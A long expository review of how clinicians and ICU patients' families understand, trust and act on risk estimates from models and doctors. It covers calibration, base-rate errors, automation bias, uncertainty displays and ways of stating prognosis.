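A valid coverage guarantee does not apply separately to the single-answer sets, which are the most likely to influence a decision. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get both "death" and "survival", which can never be wrong, and 40 get a single answer. A coverage rate of 90% allows 10 errors, all of which must be among the 40, so a quarter of the single answers could be wrong. A doctor who sees only "death" next to a claim of 90% coverage would probably assume it has a 10% chance of being wrong. Before displaying such sets, a hospital should measure how often the single answers are right, separately for "death" and "survival".

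### From exam answers to deaths

An exam question already has a correct answer. A model with all the relevant knowledge would give that answer a probability of 100%, so a lower probability reflects a gap in the model's knowledge. Whether a patient will die in the next 30 days is not yet determined, and even the best possible model might give a probability of 60%. A model trained until its confidence on exam questions matches how often its answers are right may still give probabilities of death that don't match how often patients die.

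A model's confidence in its answer is easy to confuse with a patient's risk of death because both can appear as percentages. If a model gives pneumonia a probability of 95%, that is not the patient's chance of survival. If the model is asked whether the patient will survive and gives "yes" a probability of 95%, the figure does imply a 5% risk of death. But it should be trusted only if someone has tested the model on that question, in patients with a similar death rate. The decision model that Lee and colleagues tested, for example, ranked patients very well but greatly overstated their risk of death.

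Studies that use real deaths often report only how well a model ranks patients by risk. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested an AI agent that predicted death from the information available eight hours after arrival in the emergency department. The agent's average AUROC was 0.864 for 316 patients with bleeding in the brain, 131 of whom died within 30 days. GPT-5.3 Instant did about equally well on patients with the same condition in Kuo and colleagues' study, but neither result measures calibration.

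The study also compared the agent with three intensive-care clinicians on about 72 patients. The clinicians' AUROCs for death within 30 days were 0.670, 0.720 and 0.755, and none differed significantly from the agent's. For death within 90 days, one clinician ranked the patients better than the agent did. Each clinician marked between 21% and 71% of their 30-day predictions as unsure.

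## Experiments with clinicians

A doctor or nurse who sees a risk estimate has to interpret it and decide how much weight to give it. Researchers study both steps in controlled experiments, mostly with written cases called vignettes. Some of these experiments involve no AI and test only how well clinicians handle probabilities.

### The base-rate question

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked a group of physicians how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test wrongly comes back positive in 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%. Johnson and Tubau (2015) report in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* that 18% of the physicians got it right and 45% answered 95%.

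The calculation is easier with whole people, a format that psychologists call natural frequencies. Of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and, if the test never misses a case, tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, also test positive. That makes 51 positive results, only 1 of them from a person who is ill, and 1/51 is about 2%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(disease given a positive test) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

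The test is negative for 95% of healthy people. The physicians who answered 95% probably mistook this for the chance that a person with a positive result is ill, ignoring the base rate (how common the disease is). The original question omitted how often the test detects the disease, but this doesn't justify their answer, because the chance would be even lower than 2% if the test missed some cases.

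Later groups did little better. In a 2014 repeat of the experiment, 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students gave the right answer, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 US primary care practitioners a version of the question and told them the test catches every case. The median answer was still 95%. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) got the same median from 414 family physicians in Istanbul.

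Many clinicians are also confident in their wrong answers. For *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 psychology and medical students in Germany and asked how certain they were of each answer. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. The researchers scored each answer from −4 (wrong and very certain) to +4 (right and very certain). Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. The 19 specialists and senior physicians did better than the 11 residents (−0.15 against −1.24), but these groups are small.

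How the numbers are presented makes a large difference. Johnson and Tubau describe a version of the 1978 question worded in terms of 1,000 people, which 72% of a different group of participants answered correctly. In a study that Ataç and colleagues cite, 8% of estimates were successful when participants saw a test's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of ill and healthy people it classifies correctly), compared with 73% when they saw a graph.

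A calibrated risk estimate spares clinicians this calculation because it already includes the base rate. A display that instead describes an alert as "95% accurate" makes it easy to overlook the base rate. The chance that such an alert is right would also vary from ward to ward. Hefter and colleagues give the example of a rapid COVID-19 test that detects 80% of infections and gives a negative result for 98% of uninfected people. A positive result is right 2% of the time if 5 in 10,000 people are infected, but 82% of the time if 1 in 10 is infected.

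### Estimates before and after a test

Morgan and colleagues also described patients to practitioners and asked how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table shows the practitioners' median answers and, in brackets, the range that an expert panel drew from published research.

| Disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
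|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

Every median is too high, and Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the error to the estimates before the test. For pneumonia, a negative chest X-ray should multiply the odds by about 0.33, and the practitioners' estimates implied a typical factor close to that, 0.3. But someone who starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, ends at 57% even after a correct adjustment, while someone who starts at 33% ends at 14%. The mistake could affect treatment, since 72.5% of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics after the negative X-ray.

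Practitioners also adjusted their estimates wrongly after other tests. A positive exercise stress test should roughly double the odds of heart trouble, but they typically multiplied the odds by 21. After a negative mammogram, they typically did not change their estimates.

The probabilities that such surveys treat as correct are sometimes debatable. Ataç and colleagues put the chance of COVID-19 at 56% before a test and 0.04% after a negative one, which would require a test that misses only about 3 infections in 10,000, and real tests miss many more. But errors in the reference values cannot explain why the median estimate for breast cancer after a positive mammogram was 50% in both countries.

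These results suggest that a doctor who believes a patient has an 80% chance of pneumonia may mistake a risk display's well-calibrated estimate of 30% for a model error.

Physicians also overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* used an obstetric scenario and describes the danger in childbirth, where a doctor who overestimates the chance of a safe vaginal delivery may put off an urgent caesarean.

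### Clinicians' own forecasts

Errors in a model's risk estimates matter less if clinicians' own forecasts are worse. In *Doctors and nurses subjective predictions of 6-month outcome*, Mc Lernon, Frings and colleagues (2023) asked doctors and nurses in a London neurocritical care unit to forecast how 52 patients with bleeding in the brain would be doing six months later. The clinicians made 324 forecasts within 48 hours of admission, each on a seven-point scale from no symptoms to death. They chose the exact outcome 29% of the time, and correctly forecast whether it would be good or poor (death or serious disability) 68% of the time. Forecasting a poor outcome for every patient would have done about as well, because 35 of the 52 (67%) had one.

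Doctors predicted death in 12% of their forecasts and nurses in 13% of theirs, but 36% of the patients died. Mc Lernon and colleagues interpret this as optimism. However, the clinicians had to name a single outcome, and someone who thinks a patient has a 40% chance of dying may reasonably forecast survival. Judging by the published counts, 32 of the 40 forecasts of death were correct. The other eight concerned six patients who were alive at six months, which is a worrying error rate if such a forecast leads doctors to stop treatment. Some of the correct forecasts may have come true partly because doctors limited care.

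The study cannot measure calibration because nobody stated a probability. In the comparison in the previous section, three intensive-care clinicians ranked patients with the same condition about as well as an AI agent did. Both studies are small and cover a single condition, so they are weak evidence about intensive care in general.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures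 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician saw three vignettes without AI and then six with it. The analysis covers 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong. On these diagnoses, clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI and 56% with it. Accuracy fell by 21 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 6 points among physicians.

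The ten correct suggestions at the start may explain part of the larger drop among the radiologists. Each prediction in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment came with a score from 0 to 100, so showing a number is evidently not enough to prevent over-reliance.

Much of the same team published a randomised vignette trial in *JAMA* in 2023 that included a systematically biased AI model. Jabbour and colleagues cite it as evidence that wrong predictions can lead to wrong diagnoses and that explanations do not reliably help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, supports the first point. It found 13 studies that distinguished correct from incorrect AI advice. Incorrect advice often reduced diagnostic performance, though experts were less likely to follow it.

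### Ignoring good advice

In other experiments, clinicians relied too little on the AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They rejected most of the wrong advice, but mainly because they rarely changed their answers. They switched only 10% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and kept their answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong and they were right.

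Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to estimate the chance of a urinary tract infection before and after seeing new evidence. Some saw an AI prediction, and others saw a dipstick urine test result with the same stated accuracy. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. They may have underreacted to the AI, overreacted to the dipstick, or both. Morgan and colleagues found that clinicians' reactions to test results range from accurate to far too strong.

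Trials of language models also differ in how much clinicians gained from advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised physicians to use a language model or only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six vignettes. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

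Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports a similar trial with 58 physicians in Pakistan, in which physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The Pakistani physicians had more room to improve, and the less experienced ones gained most. The model alone again did better on average than physicians who used it, but they did better than the model in about a third of cases.

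### Whether showing uncertainty helps

Supporters of uncertainty displays hope the displays will lead clinicians to follow a model's wrong advice less often without ignoring more of its correct advice. To test this, an experiment must include both kinds of advice and compare displays with and without uncertainty.

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* describes a 2023 experiment by Lester, Rowell and colleagues in which thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine vials with reference images and accepted or rejected each vial. Each pharmacist checked 100 vials without AI and 100 with it. Half saw only the AI's verdict on features such as colour and shape, while the other half also saw a histogram of the probabilities it gave to different drugs. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision.

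| AI advice (vials per 100) | No AI | AI without probabilities | AI with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly accepts a correct vial (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly rejects a correct vial (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Rightly rejects a misfilled vial (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly accepts a misfilled vial (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The histogram seems to have helped in three of the four situations, but it removed the AI's benefit in the most common one, so overall accuracy was slightly lower with it (93.1% against 94.2%). There is only very weak evidence that it helps pharmacists catch misfilled vials that the AI accepted, which is the safeguard Lester and colleagues emphasise. Each pharmacist saw only two such vials, so 83.3% and 76.7% are 25 and 23 right decisions out of 30. The groups also differed in age by about seven years on average.

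In the experiment, where 24% of vials were misfilled, the pharmacists with the histogram let through about one fewer misfilled vial per 100 vials and needlessly rejected about two more correct ones. That is a good trade if giving a patient the wrong drug is more than twice as bad as an extra check, which it surely is. If only 1.5% of vials were misfilled, the AI were always right and pharmacists reacted as they did here, the histogram would cause nearly 80 needless rejections for each additional misfilled vial caught. The value of a display, like that of a test, therefore depends on the base rate.

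In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts looked at images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong. The study had no comparison group without the score, so the score's effect on this number is unknown. The researchers then showed the experts an explanation of the uncertainty. This lowered their confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty scores, but had mixed effects on wrong predictions with low scores, where the model was confident.

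Several studies measured trust instead of decisions, and their results differ. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, a low confidence score reduced clinicians' trust compared with no score, but a high one did not significantly increase it. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines of diseased tissue on scans. With an uncertainty display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the physicians still notice bad outlines.

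None of these experiments tested an interval around a risk estimate. *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a trial planned at the University of California, San Francisco, would do so with about 100 clinicians and eight vignettes on chest pain or breathlessness. Only some predictions will come with a 95% interval, and half of all the predictions will be deliberately misleading. If the intervals are just as narrow around misleading predictions as around accurate ones, they could make the misleading ones more convincing.

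### Hiding unreliable predictions

A system can also defer to clinicians by hiding predictions it rates as unreliable. Researchers who calculate how well deferral works usually assume that clinicians then decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing some participants the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. Diagnostic accuracy was 64%, close to the 66% without AI.

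However, the clinicians made different mistakes. They missed 46% of the conditions that were present, compared with 39% without AI, and wrongly diagnosed 21% of those that were absent, compared with 27%. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35% in relative terms. Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in this group had to confirm beforehand that it was not. The predictions that remained visible may also have drawn their attention to other diagnoses.

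The experiment favoured hiding predictions, because the researchers used the right answers to pick out the unreliable ones. A real system would hide some good predictions and show some bad ones. A hospital that withholds risk estimates when there are too few similar patients should check whether staff treat "no estimate" as "low risk". An explicit warning against this might help, but the knowledge check in this experiment did not prevent the problem.

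### Explanations and the order of advice

Explanations can make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. In a *Nature Medicine* study reported by DHInsights (2026), primary care physicians and laypeople assessed images of skin lesions, and a language model's explanations did more harm than good in some situations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, apparently about the same study, adds that physicians tended to use the explanations to check their own thinking. But they deferred more to the AI when they saw its advice before forming a judgement, particularly when it came with an explanation.

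One remedy for over-reliance is to have clinicians record their own estimate before they see the model's, but this may work partly by making them ignore good advice, as the dermatologists did. Lester and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who saw AI advice after making their own decision agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right.

### What vignettes leave out

A vignette usually gives clinicians all the information they will get, in a few paragraphs. They can't re-examine the patient an hour later or consult a colleague, and they don't risk a lawsuit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnostic support from language models comes from such static cases rather than live consultations.

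These omissions could bias the results in either direction. A doctor responsible for a real patient might check a doubtful prediction more carefully, or might follow it because overruling the computer would be harder to defend if the patient died. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The researchers did not tell participants whether the system had been validated, and think many probably assumed it had been.

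The experiments also largely lack time pressure. Lester and colleagues timed the pharmacists but set no deadline, and Jabbour and colleagues used an online survey that clinicians could complete away from the ward. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive that disagreeing with a fluent system takes considerable mental effort, "especially in a busy shift". If so, experiments without time pressure may underestimate over-reliance.

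The AI in these experiments also made far more mistakes than a hospital would accept. Lester and colleagues lowered their model's accuracy from 98% to 79% to collect enough errors. Participants who see frequent errors can become suspicious within an hour, whereas staff who see one error a month may stop looking for errors.

In these AI experiments, the clinicians diagnosed lung conditions, rated mammograms and checked pills, but they never had to decide whether to continue life support after seeing a stated risk of death.

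## Surveys and trials with patients' families

Most patients in intensive care are too ill to make their own decisions, so a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for them. Surrogates must decide whether to continue life support after hearing the patient's chances, a decision that the experiments with clinicians left out. An accurate estimate helps surrogates only if they understand and believe it, and many do not.

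### How far apart doctors and families are

*Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis* (White, Ernecoff and colleagues, 2016) compared 229 surrogates' estimates of their relatives' chances of surviving the hospital stay with the estimates of the treating physicians. All 174 patients were on ventilators in a San Francisco hospital, with severity scores that implied a risk of death of roughly 40% or more. On the fifth day of ventilation, the physician and the surrogate separately marked their estimates on a scale from 0% to 100%. In 122 cases (53%), their answers were at least 20 percentage points apart. The surrogate was more optimistic in 98 of these cases and more pessimistic in 24. The 20-point cut-off comes from an earlier study, in which seriously ill patients became much less willing to stay on life support when their chances fell by that much.

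The surrogates' estimates were still much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.83 for the physicians'. But the AUROC would hardly change if every surrogate added 20 percentage points to their estimate. The physicians also had some influence over the outcome they were predicting. Of the 75 patients who died in hospital, 66 died after life support was withdrawn, and a physician's low estimate may have contributed to some of those decisions.

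In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, Carneiro, Crozatti and colleagues (2022) also checked the calibration of estimates for 118 patients in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. The physicians' estimates agreed with the observed death rates, but the surrogates' estimates were wrong over a wide range of probabilities. Many surrogates gave their relative a 100% chance of surviving. The study included only 45 deaths, so it could have missed moderate errors in the physicians' estimates.

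Talking to the physician helps only partly. *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU* (Vick, Berger and colleagues, 2024) examined 137 family meetings about patients who had spent at least ten days on a ventilator. Before and after each meeting, the physician and the surrogate estimated the patient's chance of living for another year, and the surrogate also guessed the physician's estimate. *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis* (Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues, 2021) used similar questions about the chance that patients with severe brain injuries would recover to independence in six months. For 118 of 193 patients (61%), the physician's and family's estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points.

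The table shows medians for the family meetings and means for the brain injuries.

| Study | Surrogate's own estimate | Surrogate's guess at the physician's estimate | Physician's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vick and colleagues, before the meeting | 90% | 75% | 58% |
| Vick and colleagues, after the meeting | 89.5% | 70% | 60% |
| Kiker and colleagues | 54% | 42% | 33% |

Before the family meetings, 56.9% of surrogates misjudged the physician's estimate by 20 points or more. After the meetings, 42.3% still did, and physicians misjudged the surrogate's estimate by at least 20 points in 40.5% of cases.

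### Misunderstanding and disbelief

A surrogate may misunderstand the physician's estimate, or may understand it and not believe it. In an example from Vick and colleagues, a physician gives a patient a 20% chance of surviving for a year. The surrogate thinks the physician's estimate is 50%, but personally believes the chance is 90%. The total gap is then

90 − 20 = (50 − 20) + (90 − 50) = 30 + 40 = 70 points.

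Misunderstanding accounts for 30 points and disbelief for 40. A clearer number can remove the misunderstanding, but the surrogate may still believe the probability is 90%.

For the patients with brain injuries, the average gap of 21 points was 9 points of misunderstanding and 12 of disbelief. The family meetings seem to have replaced some of the misunderstanding with disbelief. Judging by the medians, which are only a rough guide to individual differences, misunderstanding fell from 17 points to 10, while disbelief rose from 15 to about 20. Surrogates learned more about what the physician thought, but their own estimates stayed at about 90%.

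White and colleagues had complete answers for 110 of the cases with a large gap. Misunderstanding played a part in 103 of these and disbelief in 72. However, they counted even a one-point difference as misunderstanding, and a fifth of all the surrogates reported no conversation about prognosis by that time, so some were guessing at a number nobody had told them. UPMC, the health system linked to White's university, adds that surrogates generally placed the physician's estimate between their own and the physician's actual estimate, so they knew they were more hopeful than the physician but underestimated by how much.

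An experiment published in 2012 suggests that hope affects how people interpret a plain number. Eighty surrogates at three San Francisco hospitals read 16 statements about prognosis and marked what each one meant on a probability scale. Their median interpretation of "90% chance of surviving" was 90%. For "5% chance of surviving" it was 15%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 40%. Careless marking could explain some of this, because there is far more room for error above 5% than below it. But carelessness should also have lowered the answers for 90%, and the middle half of those ran from 90% to 95%.

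The researchers interviewed 15 surrogates whose interpretations grew more optimistic as the stated chances got worse. They said they needed to express optimism when the prognosis was poor, and that the patient had qualities the physician did not know about. Some of what surveys record as misunderstanding may therefore also be disbelief.

White and colleagues heard similar reasons from 71 surrogates who were more optimistic than the physician. Thirty-four wanted to maintain hope, for the patient's sake or their own, 24 believed the patient had unusual strengths, and 19 cited their religion. One said of the survey's scale, "I almost feel like if I circle 50%, then it may come true." An answer given in this spirit is not a probability estimate like a risk model's, so it makes little sense to call it badly calibrated.

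Families' belief that a patient has special strengths is harder to dismiss, because a daughter may know how her father recovered from earlier illnesses that are not in the record a model uses. The same kind of knowledge made some surrogates more pessimistic than the physician. But patients with hopeful families cannot all do better than average, and physicians ranked patients more accurately than surrogates did overall.

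Physicians may find it hard to tell whether a family disbelieves a prognosis or misunderstands it. In Kiker and colleagues' study, families whose understanding physicians rated as poor or fair were more likely to expect a better outcome than they thought the physician expected, but not significantly more likely to have misjudged the physician's estimate. Nurses' ratings showed the reverse pattern. The estimates are imprecise, so the contrast between the two professions is uncertain. A physician who mistakes disbelief for confusion will probably just repeat the number. Asking a relative "What do you think I expect to happen?" and then "What do you expect?" would distinguish disbelief from confusion.

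### What optimism changes

The ASCO Post's *Understanding the Discordance About Prognosis Between Clinicians and Terminally Ill Patients* describes a later study by White's group, in which 45% of surrogates were at least 20 points more optimistic than the physician about the patient's prognosis. Among patients who died, those with optimistic surrogates had spent 56% longer in intensive care.

This comparison does not show that optimism caused the longer stays. A family that values any extra time may both ask for more treatment and speak more hopefully. The comparison also includes only patients who died, so it misses any who survived because their families refused to give up. The result is still worrying, because longer treatment can mean more suffering for a dying patient.

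### Changing what the doctor says

If vague language causes the misunderstanding, numbers should reduce it. In *A Randomized Trial of Two Methods to Disclose Prognosis*, Lee Char, Evans and colleagues (2010) showed 169 surrogates of intensive-care patients one of two videos of a doctor talking to a fictional patient's family. In one video, the doctor says that the patient has about a 10% chance of surviving and about a 90% chance of dying. In the other, the doctor says that the patient is very unlikely to survive and very likely to die (Pallimed, *Randomized! Trial! of Prognotic Disclosure Methods!*, 2010).

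On average, surrogates who heard the numbers thought the doctor's estimate was 17% and gave 22% as their own. For those who heard only words, the figures were 16% and 26%. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the answers varied so much that the trial can't rule out a useful effect. For the surrogates' own estimates, a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval from 3 points in favour of words to 11 in favour of numbers. According to Pallimed, only half of the surrogates who heard a plain "10%" reported 10% as the doctor's view.

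Both videos followed good practice, and the verbal version was blunt. Pallimed points out that numbers might still work better than the phrases families often hear, such as "she may not make it". Surrogates who trusted physicians less gave estimates that differed more from what they thought the doctor believed.

Evasive answers mislead families. In *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* (Oppenheim, Lee and colleagues, 2020), 302 close relatives of people with severe lung disease imagined that their family member was in intensive care and that they had asked the doctor what was most likely to happen. Each then watched one of four answers. A real intensive-care doctor had given each answer in an earlier simulation, expecting the patient to die and believing afterwards that they had conveyed the risk of death.

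In the direct answer, the doctor said that the patient would most likely not survive, though this was not certain. Two indirect answers described either what had happened to similar patients or how the patient's organs might fail. In the fourth answer, the doctor changed the subject to the patient's values and decisions the family might face. Compared with relatives who heard the direct answer, those who heard either indirect answer thought the doctor gave the patient a 10-point higher chance of survival, and those who heard the change of subject thought it was 19 points higher.

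Relatives' own estimates rose by similar amounts, although only the 19-point increase after the change of subject was statistically significant. The difference between their own estimates and what they thought the doctor believed was almost the same in every group. Clear language therefore seems to lower a family's expectations but leave them more optimistic than they think the doctor is. These relatives were at home and not in a crisis, so the stress of intensive care cannot explain that optimism.

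Families also can't tell when they have misunderstood. Between 62% and 68% of each group felt confident they knew what the doctor thought, whichever answer they had heard. A hospital testing a risk display should therefore ask relatives what they think the number means, because asking whether the display was clear would reveal little.

Vick and colleagues counted how many of 13 recommended behaviours each physician showed in the family meetings, such as discussing prognosis, using the word "death" and checking what the family had understood. Overall, the number of behaviours had no significant association with how well surrogates understood the physician's estimate afterwards. Among surrogates who had misjudged that estimate by at least 20 points before the meeting, each extra behaviour was associated with 1.7 points less misunderstanding afterwards. This was an exploratory analysis of 78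 people, but it suggests that careful communication matters most for those who start out furthest from the physician's view.

### Giving families a model's estimate

The family meetings came from a randomised trial, the closest test here of what happens when surrogates see a model's estimate. The trial covered 277 patients and 416 surrogates in 13 intensive care units, according to I.M. Matters' *Decision aid did not help surrogates, clinicians agree on treatment goals* (2019). Half of the families used a website that gave a personalised estimate of the patient's prognosis, explained the treatment options and included questions about what the patient valued. The other families received the usual information, and both groups then met the doctors.

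Surrogates who used the website understood the physicians' views better and felt less torn about the decision, but they did not come to agree with the physicians. The gap between surrogates' and clinicians' estimates of one-year survival shrank by only 1.7 points more than in the group without it (95% interval, 8.3 points more to 4.8 points less). The surrogates' median estimate was 86.0% with the website and 92.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The prediction model's median was 56% and the physicians' was 50%, so families who heard both would usually have heard broadly similar figures.

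The website also did not change treatment decisions or patients' outcomes. Of the surrogates who used it, 43% favoured more aggressive treatment than they said the patient would have wanted. Wrong beliefs about survival might explain some of these choices, but a relative may also find it unbearable to be the one who stops treatment, and a better probability estimate cannot help with that. *Protocol for a randomized trial of a scalable, interactive tool* (Olszewski, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a new trial of a tool for surrogates in intensive care.

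People also override computed estimates of their own risk, often because they believe it is higher. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, a systematic review, found that 87% of people could repeat the risk they had just received. In one study in the review, only 17% of those who remembered their number believed that it was their risk, while 71% thought their risk was higher. In another, people's belief about their risk matched the number they remembered 45% of the time and was higher 47% of the time. Hope therefore doesn't explain all disbelief, which seems to be a common reaction to any statistic presented as describing one person.

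None of these trials tested how surrogates respond to an estimate they know comes from an AI system. The results suggest that they might discount it, because surrogates who distrust a source stay further from its estimate, and because the objection that a doctor does not know the patient applies more strongly to a program. But a language model can produce a long argument for its number, and in the skin-lesion experiments such explanations sometimes did more harm than good. A family might follow a confident, well-worded estimate from a chatbot more readily than a doctor's 10%, even if no one has checked the chatbot's calibration.

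### Words, percentages and "out of 100"

Words alone are a poor way to state a probability. In *Discussing life expectancy with surgical patients* (Clarke, Kennedy and MacDonagh, 2008), 120 outpatients aged 50 to 90 marked the percentage they thought various phrases meant. On average, they put both "almost certain" and a "good" chance of being alive in ten years at 74.5%. Individual answers ranged from 12% to 100% for "almost certain" and from 0% to 95% for "almost impossible". Some patients must have misread the task, but a doctor who uses such phrases can't know what probability a given family will take them to mean.

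People can misunderstand percentages too. The patients also answered five simple questions about someone with a 70% chance of being alive in ten years, such as whether that person was equally likely to be dead or alive, and only 20% got all five right. Even people who understand a percentage may not know whether it is large. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how doctors explain the risk of broken bones, reports that patients often regard a score of 20% or more as low or intermediate, although doctors consider it high. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recommends putting numbers beside verbal descriptions, which makes people's interpretations more consistent.

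A common alternative is to describe the risk in a group of people. Riley and colleagues suggest telling a patient with a 30% risk of death that, of 100 people with the same characteristics, the model predicts that 70 will be alive after five years and 30 will not. This wording gives both outcomes and makes clear that the number describes a group.

Risks should always be stated out of the same number of people. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2011) cites an experiment in which people rated a cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is nearly twice as high. *Beyond Fracture Probability* uses the term "denominator neglect" for this tendency to focus on the number of deaths and ignore the size of the group.

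Saying "out of 100" may not help lay people as much as it helps doctors with the base-rate question, which requires a calculation. A family usually has to understand only a single number. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* compared several ways of showing survival rates after breast cancer treatment and found no significant differences in comprehension. The format did not affect the women's hypothetical treatment decisions either.

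People don't reliably prefer the displays they understand best, but their preferences may affect whether they look at a display at all. Of the surgical outpatients, 58% ranked numbers with pictures first or second among six options, while 8% ranked numbers alone first and 8% ranked words alone first. Of the four graphs, they liked a survival curve best, and 76% ranked rows of faces last, calling them childish or confusing.

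### Decimals

Witteman and colleagues tested the effect of decimals by giving 3,422 American adults a made-up lifetime risk of kidney cancer from a mock online calculator. Some saw 2%, while others saw a slightly higher or lower figure with up to three decimal places, such as 2.1%, 2.13% or 2.133%. Between 7% and 10% more participants found the whole number highly believable. People who saw decimals also had 30% to 39% lower odds of remembering the risk to within 50% of the figure they were shown.

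Decimals had a very small effect on believability, and when participants saw two versions together, most judged them equivalent. The test used a risk of 2%, where decimals matter more than they do at 60%. If they bring no benefit even at 2%, there is no reason to include them in a display for families.

Extra digits can also hide a much larger disagreement between calculators. Witteman and colleagues entered the details of a 55-year-old woman into two breast cancer risk calculators. One gave her a ten-year risk of 2.1%, and the other gave 5.05399%.

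### Chance of survival or chance of death

A 90% chance of survival and a 10% chance of death are the same estimate, but people may treat them differently. Carneiro and colleagues randomly varied whether they asked surrogates and physicians about the patient's chance of surviving or of dying. Surrogates' answers had an AUROC of 0.69 when they were asked about survival and 0.56, barely better than guessing, when they were asked about death. Physicians did about equally well with both questions.

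The surrogates' 95% intervals overlap widely (0.56–0.80 and 0.42–0.69), so the difference could be due to chance. The trial also varied the question that surrogates answered, not the information they received. The result is a reason for researchers to word such questions consistently, but it is weak evidence about what a display should show. Designers can avoid choosing between the two figures by giving both, as the doctor in Lee Char and colleagues' video did.

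### Ranges around an estimate

Lay people may not be able to use an interval, however strong the statistical case for showing one. Most of the evidence on this comes from subjects other than survival in intensive care.

In a breast cancer study covered by the review of personalised cancer risks, people recalled their risk equally well whether they saw a single number, a range or both. Understanding a range is harder than remembering it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which women saw a graph of the benefit of breast screening with a confidence interval. The interval confused the less-educated women and lowered their trust in the information, while women with more education generally wanted patients to see the interval.

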